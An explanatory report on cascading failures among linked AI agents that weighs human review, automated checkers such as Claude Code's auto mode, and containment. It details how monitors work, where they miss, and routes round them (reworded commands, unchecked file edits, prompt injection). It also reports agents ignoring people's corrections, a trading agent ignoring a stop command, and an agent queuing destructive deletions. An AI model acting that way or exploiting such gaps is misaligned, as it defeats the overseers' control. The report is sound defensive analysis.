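# Cascading failures in connected AI systems and whether human review stops them

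## What a cascading failure is and where people can check it

A cascading failure occurs when a fault in one part of a system causes faults in the parts that depend on it, so that the harm grows as it spreads. In the textbook example, an electricity grid, one line fails and its load shifts to nearby lines. Some of those overload and fail too, and a whole region can lose power from one defective component. Faults spread differently in software, where one program passes a wrong figure, a stolen password or a bad instruction to the next, which acts on it as it would on any other input.

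Companies now give some of this work to AI systems that act on one another's outputs, and specialists disagree about how to keep a small fault from becoming a large one. Some want a person to check what the systems do. Others would leave most of the checking to other programs, which work faster and don't get tired. A third group focuses on designing the systems to limit how far any fault can spread, whether or not anyone notices it.

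### Agents, links and credentials

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, together with software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop in which it plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the tools available, observes the outcome and repeats. An agent handling a complaint might look up the order, find that the parcel went missing, issue a refund and check that the money went through. "Plans" here means that the model produces text that would count as a plan if a person had written it. The software then turns that text into actions.

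A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know, even if they don't communicate directly. For example, if a sales agent writes a file to a shared folder and an accounting agent later reads it, the accounting agent's behaviour depends on the sales agent's.

An agent needs a credential to do anything in a company's systems. A credential is a password, a key or a token, which is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. A system will often give access to whoever presents a valid credential.

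### The starting fault and its spread

This report uses the definition of cascading failures in AI agents from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a community of security specialists that publishes lists of the most serious software risks. In December 2025 it released a list of ten risks for agent systems, with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners, according to OWASP (2025). Cascading failures are entry ASI08. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by the list's co-lead, defines them as a single fault or malicious event that spreads across linked agents and amplifies harm through their chained actions.

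ASI08 covers how a fault spreads and leaves its origin to other entries. Adversa AI's *Cascading failures in agentic AI*, a security vendor's guide, quotes OWASP's wording that the category "focuses on the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin". Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, another vendor's training lesson, makes the same distinction. A leaked credential falls under ASI03 (identity and privilege abuse), and missing encryption between agents falls under ASI07 (insecure inter-agent communication). One incident can therefore belong to two entries, and fixing the origin does not undo the spread. For example, a company that replaces a stolen key still has to recover whatever the thief used it to take.

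A cascade can also start without an attacker. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a security agent mistakes harmless network traffic for the start of an attack. Other defence agents accept the alert as authoritative and run their automated responses, which cause all of the damage by shutting down services and cutting off parts of the network.

Definitions differ on how a cascade starts. In a separate guide to scoring agent risks, OWASP describes a cascade as beginning with a security compromise in one agent, yet the same entry includes accidental false outputs that pass from agent to agent. Reid and colleagues concentrate on the accidental kind, in which one agent produces an erroneous output and the next accepts it as valid input. Both kinds spread in much the same way, and they can also spread through ordinary scripts with no AI in them. OWASP also describes "harmful collaboration", in which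 every agent follows safe and valid instructions but the combined result is still destructive. This is harder for any definition to cover because there is no starting fault. A reviewer who looks at outputs one at a time may see nothing to reject.

It is less clear how often cascading failures happen than how they would happen. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) insist that its risks are not theoretical. They name an incident or exploit for six of the ten entries, but not for cascading failures. When OWASP surveyed contributors to its scoring guide in December 2025, they ranked cascading failures among the less severe risks on average. OWASP interprets this to mean that respondents saw a downstream risk, whose severity appears only after something else has gone wrong. That seems plausible, but the survey recorded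 expert opinion and did not count incidents.

### One company and three faults

A hypothetical online retailer runs three agents. The support agent answers customers' emails and can request refunds. The billing agent charges cards and pays the refunds. Each night the reporting agent totals the day's sales and sends the figures to the managers and to a program that orders stock. All three work in one shared folder and use the same access key for the customer database and the payment system. A separate key encrypts the messages they exchange, so only someone with that key can read them.

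The retailer is somewhat ahead of common practice. When Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026, they had not yet seen organisations deliberately connect agents across several business functions. But they found that agents working for different staff may interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

One line of leaked text can lead to both a data breach and a theft. Suppose a customer writes to ask why a refund has not arrived, and the support agent pastes a technical log containing the access key into its reply. The customer, or anyone who later gets into that mailbox, can now download every customer's records. The same key opens the payment system, so that person can also send refunds to their own card. The billing agent pays them because each request carries a valid credential. The reporting agent then counts them as ordinary returns, so managers reading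 its figures would attribute the loss to unhappy customers.

The failure in that story spreads mainly through the shared key. OWASP warns that agents often share accounts or keys for convenience, so compromising one effectively compromises every other agent with the same identity. Separate keys do not remove the problem if agents pass them along. Sotiropoulos describes a programming assistant that hands a task to a less privileged agent and, in doing so, leaks its powerful token for GitHub, a site that stores software code. An attacker then sends that agent a crafted request, and the agent uses the token to delete a private code collection or make it public.

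A flawed automated process can do as much damage with no outsider involved. Suppose an update changes the retailer's price file from dollars to cents, and nobody changes the billing agent's instructions to match. A $20 kettle now appears as 2,000, and the billing agent charges $2,000 for it. When customers complain, the support agent requests refunds, but the billing agent rejects them because they exceed its limit of $500 per refund. The support agent's software treats the rejection as a temporary error and retries every few seconds, until the payment system slows down for everyone. The reporting agent also reports record revenue, and the stock program, which orders in proportion to revenue, orders a hundred times too many kettles.

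The retries follow a scenario in OWASP's guide, in which loan and fraud-detection agents wrongly treat failed data checks as temporary glitches and repeat their requests until they overwhelm the core systems. The retailer's refund limit was a safeguard, but it contributed to the failure.

A failure that starts with weak encryption is harder to notice. Suppose the software generated the message key from its installation date. An outsider who has recorded the network traffic can try likely dates until one decrypts it. After reading messages for some weeks, the outsider writes one in the right format, encrypts it with the key, and tells the billing agent to pay a customer's refund into a different account. The billing agent accepts the message because the retailer's design treats successful decryption as proof that the support agent sent it. The same key protects the sales figures sent to the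 reporting agent, so the outsider can alter those too and hide the missing money. A digital signature, which shows who wrote a message, would have exposed the forged refund message unless the outsider also had the signing key. OWASP lists weak or missing encryption alongside missing checks on a message's integrity and sender, and warns that such gaps let attackers inject commands and tamper with data.

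The kettle error produces figures that anyone would question. A forged refund of $35 looks like every other refund of $35.

### Where a person can check

Human review means a person checks an output or an action and can block, correct or undo it. A system like the retailer's has four points where this can happen.

The earliest point for a check is before an action, when the agent stops and shows a person an approval prompt, a request to go ahead. Reid and colleagues note that the software around the model can include such checkpoints, and Sotiropoulos lists approval of each action among his main recommendations. This check can prevent the first harm as well as the later ones. It also takes a lot of people's time, because someone has to answer every prompt, including the great majority that concern sound actions.

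A company can instead have a person review only the cases that monitoring software flags. The software pauses the agent when it detects anything unusual and alerts the reviewer. Reid and colleagues suggest checking data each time one agent passes it to another, either with fixed rules, such as a permitted range for a price, or with a separate AI model that flags implausible values. The reviewer then sees far fewer cases but depends on the monitor to pick them. In the false-attack example, the alert itself was the fault, so a reviewer would have helped by rejecting it.

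Periodic audits come later still, when an auditor reads the records for faults that nobody caught at the time. This is harder with several agents, because each has only part of the information and the auditor may have to reconstruct the chain of events. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend logging what each agent inferred from a message as well as the message itself. Such a log would show the retailer's auditor that the billing agent had read 2,000 as dollars.

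Finally, a person can halt the system. OWASP stresses that the off switch must work independently of the agent. In its example, a trading agent misreads an instruction, makes unauthorised trades and ignores the software command to stop, so staff have to disconnect it from the network by hand. A rule that halts a process automatically when a measurement passes a limit is called a circuit breaker, and belongs with the methods for limiting spread. Because halting doesn't repair the harm already done, Reid and colleagues also list rollback, which returns the system to its last known good state.

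The four checks would serve the retailer very unevenly.

| Point of review | Access key leaked by email | Price file in cents | Message key guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action | Stops the leak if someone reads outgoing emails closely enough to spot the key | Stops the first $2,000 charge, if charges need approval | Shows a refund of normal size, apparently from the support agent |
| When an alert is raised | Works if the monitor flags mass downloads | Works at once with a simple limit on prices | Probably no alert |
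| Periodic audit | Finds the key in a sent email, perhaps weeks later | Finds the error, though customers will have complained first | Finds refunds paid into accounts that customers do not recognise |
| Halting the system | Stops further refunds but cannot recall the copied records | Stops the charges and retries, leaving stock orders to cancel | Stops the forgeries until restart, unless the company changes the key |

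### What the checks depend on

Whether human review stops a cascade depends on five questions. The first is whether the fault grows at all, because reviewers have less to stop if most errors die out. An error may die out if downstream agents correct or ignore it, and the outcome depends on how many new faults each fault causes on average.

Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can cascade faster than a human can intervene, and SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, makes a similar point. Judging by the retailer example, the time available to intervene varies within a single incident. The retries begin within seconds, while the stock order waits for the nightly report and a supplier may take days to ship it.

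Human review depends on whether the faulty output reaches a person and whether that person notices the fault. Most of what the retailer's agents produce goes to another agent or into the shared folder, where no employee has any reason to look. When people do see a machine's output, they tend to accept it without enough checking, a habit known as automation bias. OWASP has a separate entry, ASI09, for cases in which an agent's confident explanation leads someone to approve a harmful action.

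The chances of meeting these conditions multiply. If one in five faulty outputs reaches a reviewer in time to act on it, and the reviewer notices half of those, review stops one fault in ten.

Showing that human review improves results requires comparing how decisions turn out with and without it. A good catch rate (the share of faulty outputs that reviewers stop) is not enough, because reviewers also reject sound outputs and slow down work that was going well.

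## The case for human review

Supporters of human review accept that people are slower than software and often miss things. They argue that a person can notice faults that every model in a system would miss, and can be held accountable for what happens next. In *When nobody checks the work* (2026), Claudia Roda, who holds a UNESCO chair in AI and human rights, argues that AI tools can change software faster than people can check or fully understand the changes. She wants organisations to make sure their capacity for human review keeps pace.

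Roda wrote after two outages in one week of November 2026. Microsoft's cloud office services failed worldwide for about a day, and the US Federal Aviation Administration then halted every departing flight for more than four hours. Nobody has linked either failure to AI. Roda treats them as a warning because each began with a routine change whose effects the existing safeguards neither detected nor contained. However, the outages do not clearly support human review. Microsoft's fault had lain dormant since an earlier upgrade, so a person approving the later change might have seen nothing wrong. The aviation agency's backup ran on the same network as its main system, and better review of the router replacement that began the outage would not have changed that.

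### What a person knows that the models don't

The argument starts from a weakness in using one model to check another, which is that models built in similar ways tend to get the same things wrong. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others of more than 350 language models. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models guessing among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent witnesses. The 60% figure doesn't give the share of errors that a checking model would miss, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong.

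Adding more agents may not help. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail together on the same inputs. They also describe a conformity bias, which leads agents to reinforce one another's errors instead of evaluating them independently. Reid and colleagues recommend mixing models from different developers, but they also give an example where this failed.

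The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, made up a contact list of 93 people. It asked another agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to look up the list. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Each had spent more than eight hours searching when a person stepped in and ended the search.

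The people watching were right because their beliefs didn't depend on the shared folder. The second step in the argument is that a person brings knowledge from outside the system. A manager at the hypothetical retailer knows roughly what a kettle costs, whatever the price file contains. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive based at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. The contractor would spot both mistakes immediately. Reid and colleagues propose a form with required fields, so that the agent stops and asks if the departure airport is blank, but the contractor still has to supply the answer.

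A person can also ask whether the task itself makes sense. An agent may check that it has completed its own part of the work while nothing in the system compares the final result with what the user wanted. Reid and colleagues call this a "task verification gap". The retailer's stock program can calculate an order correctly from the revenue figure, but it takes someone who knows the business to question an order for a hundred times the usual number of kettles.

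This is a narrower job than checking the machine's work line by line. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, quotes Lisanne Bainbridge on the difference in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). She argued in 1983 that an operator cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions are acceptable. She thought this left the human monitor with "an impossible task". The case for review depends on that looser judgement being useful anyway. It probably is for the kettles, but it would do little against the forged $35 refund.

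An employer can dismiss a careless employee and a court can hold a person liable, but neither threat works on an AI agent. Reid and colleagues therefore want each agent to have an identifiable owner who answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the limits placed on it. They suggest settling this in advance, because harm can come from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive mistake to trace afterwards. Naming an owner gives someone a reason to look for faults, though it doesn't make that person better at finding them. The EDPS warns against using a human reviewer to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

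### The xz Utils backdoor

The strongest real example of a person catching what everything else had missed involves ordinary software and no AI agents. In late February 2024, a contributor using the name Jia Tan added a backdoor to xz Utils, a free file-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. The backdoor was hidden code that would let an attacker run commands on other people's computers. Schneier (2024) writes in *XZ Utils Backdoor* that it was weeks away from entering Debian and Red Hat, two major versions of Linux. Alex Stamos of the security company SentinelOne, quoted by Windows Central, thought it could have been more widespread and effective than any earlier backdoor.

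Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found it by accident while measuring a very small difference in the database's speed. He needed an otherwise idle machine, but the program that handles remote logins kept using the processor in short bursts, even though the only login attempts were failed ones from automated scanners. Freund ran a profiler, a tool that shows which code is using the processor, and traced much of the activity to a component of xz. Oddly, the profiler did not show a name for the code that was running. He then remembered a strange warning from his automated database tests a few weeks earlier, just after he had installed some updates.

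Processor activity caught Freund's attention before he measured any delay at login. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), he calls the popular story that a half-second delay made him suspicious a myth. His message to a security mailing list, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), reports that a login attempt took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He used this delay as a quick test of whether the backdoor was running. For a while he kept finding innocent explanations, and at first he blamed Debian's packaging rather than xz itself.

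He published his findings on 29 March, and developers had a fix within hours. By then, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, the code had reached some test versions of Linux, as well as openSUSE Tumbleweed, which receives updates continuously.

Much of this fits the argument for review. An automated test had already produced a warning, but it meant little until someone who knew how an idle computer should behave connected it with a second oddity. But nobody had asked Freund to review xz, and he didn't belong to the project. The attacker got in through the maintainer, whose job was to guard the code. Thomas Roccia, a Microsoft security researcher who appeared on the podcast with Freund, describes how Jia Tan spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust while other accounts pressed the maintainer to hand over control. Freund caught the fault by chance about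 a month after the planned human check had failed.

### Famous catches and unknown misses

On the day of the disclosure, Freund commented as andresfreund in *A backdoor in xz* (2024) that the discovery "required a lot of coincidences". He also wrote on social media that "we got unreasonably lucky here" and could not count on it happening again, a remark that NPR (2024) later put to him in an interview. Roccia asked how many similar backdoors nobody had detected.

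His question raises a selection problem. People remember a dramatic catch, while a missed fault can stay unknown for years, so we can learn almost nothing from famous catches about the share of faults that people catch. The same objection applies to the US State Department's detection of forged login tokens in 2023.

Freund's answer on the podcast is that few projects would give an attacker so much access to so many machines, that those few now get closer scrutiny, and that developers have caught other attempts earlier. This is somewhat reassuring about backdoors in Linux, but it doesn't help much with the general problem, because developers don't know about the attempts they missed.

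Successful reviews go unrecorded too, since nobody writes an article when a clerk rejects a wrong refund. Reid and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents capture harms only once they become public, so they miss the subtler failures that companies discover internally. The known cases could therefore make review look better or worse than it is.

Measuring how many errors reviewers catch is a better reply than relying on anecdotes. Reid and colleagues recommend adding known errors to the reviewers' normal queue and counting how many they stop. If the retailer planted 50 forged refunds over a month and its staff stopped 20, their catch rate for that kind of fault would be 40%. The company can also have someone re-examine a sample of real past cases with plenty of time, then compare the results with what reviewers catch under their usual workload. Trials of reviewers work in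 much the same way, and they are better evidence than xz. Their weakness is that somebody has to think of a fault before planting it, and the xz backdoor was valuable to its author because nobody was expecting it.

### What Article 14 requires

European lawmakers have made human oversight compulsory for some systems without waiting for such measurements. The EU's AI Act sets special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use in hiring or lending. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the online text of the provision, the provider that puts such a system on the market must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider must enable the people doing this, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

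- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Nothing here requires a person to approve every output. The only strict approval rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police, migration, border and asylum authorities may be exempt.

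The drafters gave their reasons in a preamble to the law, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Recital 73*. They wanted overseers to be able to make informed decisions about "if, when and how to intervene". They also wanted, where appropriate, built-in limits that the system cannot override, so they weren't relying on human judgement alone.

The clause on automation bias is unusual because it writes a finding from psychology into law, but it requires very little. A reviewer can be aware of the bias and still give in to it at the end of a long shift. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The employer, for instance, decides how long a shift lasts. Enforcement may also be hard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that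 traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with a requirement for effective oversight. It is much harder for an inspector to confirm that someone would press a stop button in time than to confirm that the button exists.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and lending. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Agents that handle refunds and kettle orders would probably fall outside both groups.

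### Time, information, skill and authority

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems will themselves have to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. EDPS and Reid and colleagues set similar conditions, and both warn of the consequences when these are not met. EDPS considers that just adding a person to the process is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes.

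Reviewers need enough time, and how much depends on the judgement they have to make. In an example from the EDPS, confirming that a photograph shows someone driving is quicker than deciding whether it shows a traffic offence. Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing or pausing the agents when the queue exceeds it. Few companies will like this, because speed is a large part of why they bought the agents.

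Reviewers also need information they can use. No single agent's records show everything that happened, so Reid and colleagues suggest attaching a readable summary to each handoff, stating the objective, the task and which agent passed it to which. However, the EDPS warns that a simple, coherent explanation can make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.

Skill depends partly on training. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers received computer-generated scores for the risk of severe partner violence, but according to the EDPS, they often lacked the training to interpret the scores. Skill can also fade if a person only approves a machine's decisions. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving a share of decisions for people to make themselves.

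Reviewers who spot a fault must have the authority to act on it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories. Advisers could formally overrule it, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. For AI agents, Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools, undo actions it has prepared and switch the work to manual. The people in the AI Village who only told the agents that there was no list had no success.

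EDPS adds that reviewers must want to prevent harm, which depends heavily on what their employer rewards. Staff working on Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, had the formal power to reject a notice. But their managers set targets for the number of notices issued, and many employees processed notices without proper review.

Meeting all these conditions for every action would take a lot of resources. Reid and colleagues therefore reserve human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible or unfamiliar, or that the system has low confidence in, and leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules.

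## The case for automated checkers

Supporters of automated checkers would let software review much more than low-risk actions. An automated checker is a program, often itself an AI model, that allows or blocks another system's outputs. It can check actions about as fast as agents produce them, and it applies the same rules however many it has already checked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent, approve 97% of the actions it asks them about. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show how many faults people miss.

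In August 2026 Anthropic made a checker called auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans, after a trial in which it blocked far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. The company also describes a long internal session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software. Claude had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A person who checked ten minutes later might have found the jobs gone. As with the xz discovery, this catch is known because somebody chose to publicise it.

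### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the current manual, sets out a fixed order of steps for checking each action, and the first step that applies decides the outcome.

1. The user or company can list actions that Claude Code must always allow, always refuse or always ask about. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
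2. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in its project folder, with a few protected exceptions.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks the action. This includes most commands and anything that reaches the network.

The classifier works in two stages, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from the launch. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same information and reasons step by step. On 10,000 actions from employees' sessions, the first stage alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5%, and the second cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also allowed some dangerous actions that the first had caught. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%.

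The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's actions and the project's standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because the agent might produce a persuasive but wrong justification. Claude Code also withholds the contents of files and web pages, because they may contain instructions planted to hijack an AI model (prompt injection). The drawback is that if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

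By default, the classifier treats only the project folder and the online code repositories already connected to it as trusted. It blocks the agent from sending sensitive data elsewhere, deleting cloud storage in bulk, changing live systems or writing a working password into a file. Users can lift many of these blocks, but only by naming the exact action. In its configuration guide, Anthropic explains that "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history, while "force-push this branch" does. No request lifts the built-in block on sending private data out. To send it, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

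Auto mode also covers work that one agent delegates to another. The classifier checks the task before the second agent starts, then each of its actions, then its report. The first check is needed because the second agent's instructions are written by an agent but appear where a user's request would, so everything in them would look authorised. If the classifier flags the report, Claude Code still delivers it with a warning, so a faulty result can reach the next agent.

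When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Harmful actions that the classifier allows don't count toward these limits, so an agent whose harmful actions are all allowed won't trigger the pause through them. The fallback also requires a user who can respond. When Claude Code runs unattended with no way to ask, it refuses the action and the agent keeps working. At launch, reaching either limit ended such a run.

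### How much auto mode misses

The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate, based on about nine misses in 52 actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier accepted this as permission for a force-push.

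Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested auto mode by inserting simulated attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic used one set of results to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tried a second set that Anthropic never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

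The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had already studied, which could exaggerate the improvement, though probably not by much. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the changes Anthropic reports would bring that rate to just under 8%. The attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

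Another test gave a perfect score but provides less evidence about the checker. The company Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against three recent Claude models running auto mode, and none succeeded. But without auto mode or other added safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. The result is therefore mostly due to the models themselves, which left very few attacks for auto mode to stop.

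### Tracking where a file came from

Some actions look harmless unless the checker knows what happened several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The agent may send files and the auditor is an approved recipient, so nothing in the request itself is wrong.

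Their monitor keeps a record of what the agent actually does, ignoring the agent's own account. From this it builds a map of which files came from which. When the agent makes a file z from inputs x₁ to xₖ, the monitor applies this rule:

L(z) ⊇ L(x₁) ∪ L(x₂) ∪ … ∪ L(xₖ)

L(z) is the set of sources that z may contain material from. The rule requires it to include every source of every input, which deliberately errs toward including too much. The invoices stay in the history of report.csv even if the agent used only one line of them. A proper summary would also have the invoices in its history, so the monitor has to consider how the agent made the file as well as what went into it.

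Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor computes the combined effect and returns one of three verdicts: "unknown" if the record is incomplete, "violation" if the effect would break the user's rules, and "allowed" otherwise. Because the monitor checks for an incomplete record first, it never treats a gap in the record as evidence that an action is safe.

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor at 120 points where the next action would break the rules. It detected 107 of these violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alarms at 120 harmless points. They then let the monitor block any action it classified as a violation or "unknown". One agent carried out unauthorised actions in 52 of 120 runs without the monitor (43.3%) and in six of 120 with it (5.0%). The number of harmless tasks the agent finished fell slightly, from 104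 to 100 out of 120. A second agent had similar results.

The 120 violations were five scripted variants of each of 24 scenarios, so they were less varied than 120 separate scenarios would be. Both agents also ran on small models well behind the current best. Still, the tests give good evidence that the monitor's accumulated history matters. With it, the monitor caught 86.2% of violations that depended on earlier steps. When the researchers removed it, the monitor caught only 20.0%.

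This design might even help the hypothetical retailer with the forged $35 refund. If the monitor recorded messages between agents, it would find no record of the support agent sending that request and should return "unknown".

### Shared mistakes and missing records

One objection to auto mode is that it uses one Claude model to check another, and similar models often make the same mistakes. The classifier is Claude Sonnet 5 by default, but Anthropic notes that it can be the same model that runs the session. The known misses fit this objection, since the agent reads too much permission into a vague request and the classifier makes the same mistake.

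Anthropic's main protection is to give the agent and the classifier different information. That should help when a web page has misled the agent, because the classifier never receives the page. It helps much less when both misread the user's own words. Hossain and colleagues' monitor avoids some of this problem because its checks make no extra calls to a language model. However, somebody still has to state the user's restrictions precisely enough for the monitor to test them.

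Withholding information creates a different weakness, because a checker can't judge what it doesn't receive. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, note that the same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file the command refers to. They built 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked the agent to run did hidden damage. When auto mode handled approvals, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. Their version of auto mode used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the result is better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's current product.

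Their remedy is to run the command first in an isolated copy of the project. A model then judges a short report of what changed, and the system either keeps the result or undoes it. Replacing auto mode's classifier with this method cut the share of harmful outcomes to 6.9%, and the method wrongly blocked only 2.0% of matching harmless tasks. But undoing a command can't retrieve data that has already been sent out, so the copy must have no internet access. A tool could also behave differently the next time it runs.

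Some actions never reach the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Of the actions that changed something, 36.8% bypassed the classifier because they were edits to files in the project folder. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked. The requests were unusually hard and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, so the 81.0% is not a current miss rate. However, according to the manual, most edits to files in the project folder still bypass the classifier. The retailer's change from dollars to cents could easily be one of them.

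Showing the checker everything would create other problems. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) warns that more information brings higher costs, longer delays and more openings for prompt injection. Models also perform worse on very long inputs, which weakens the claim that a checker never tires. Origin tracking also suffers when information is missing. When Hossain and colleagues withheld part of the record, their monitor's catch rate for violations that depended on earlier steps fell to 63.8%. Blocking every unknown then cut the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%.

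### A checker can fail too

Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, argues that automated control must be complex to handle many different situations, but that the complexity makes the whole system harder for people to understand. In a situation the automation can't handle, its response may make matters worse. He thinks the unexpected behaviour of complex control systems contributes to the worst failures, and cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example.

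Hochstein expects that agents that repair faults in live systems will one day try to fix a complicated fault, make it worse, and only then involve people. Those people would have to work out both the original problem and what the agents had done, possibly while the agents kept intervening.

His argument applies less strongly to a checker that can only allow or block, because it takes no new actions of its own. But blocking can also do harm, as the retailer's refund limit did. Auto mode blocks changes to live systems by default, and one of those might be an urgent repair. It can also be misconfigured. Anthropic warns that a company writing its own list of absolute blocks will discard the built-in rule against sending private data out unless the list includes a particular keyword. Anthropic designed Claude Code to refuse an action if the classifier breaks down and gives no verdict, so the likely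 result is stalled work.

### Which decisions stay with people

Even with auto mode available, Anthropic recommends that people themselves review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the live systems that customers depend on. Wu and colleagues give similar advice about their own method. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending "unknown" verdicts to a person, along with a statement of what evidence is missing.

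This is close to the position of Reid and colleagues, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about how many actions need human review. Someone also has to identify those actions in advance, and a new price file may not look high-stakes until the kettles are priced at $2,000.

A company can enforce the advice by requiring approval for chosen commands while auto mode handles the rest. But these rules match the start of a command, and Anthropic acknowledges that the same command written differently can avoid the approval prompt.

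In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on Anthropic's announcement, Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he wants more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection, and he would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

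## The case for limiting how far a fault can spread

Supporters of containment expect every checker, human or machine, to miss something, so they want to limit the damage a missed fault can do. Willison prefers agents without dangerous access for the same reason.

The idea is much older than AI agents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. The parts are also tightly coupled, meaning that a change in one soon affects the others. Minor faults can then combine before anyone works out what is happening.

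Perrow developed the argument from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. After a relief valve failed, operators saw pressure rising in one part of the cooling system and cut back the emergency water supply, as some experts had advised. But pressure in the reactor core was falling, and the loss of cooling made the damage worse. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow writes that operators facing an incomprehensible accident usually assume it is one they understand, and act on that assumption. A person called in to review a cascade between AI agents could easily make the same mistake.

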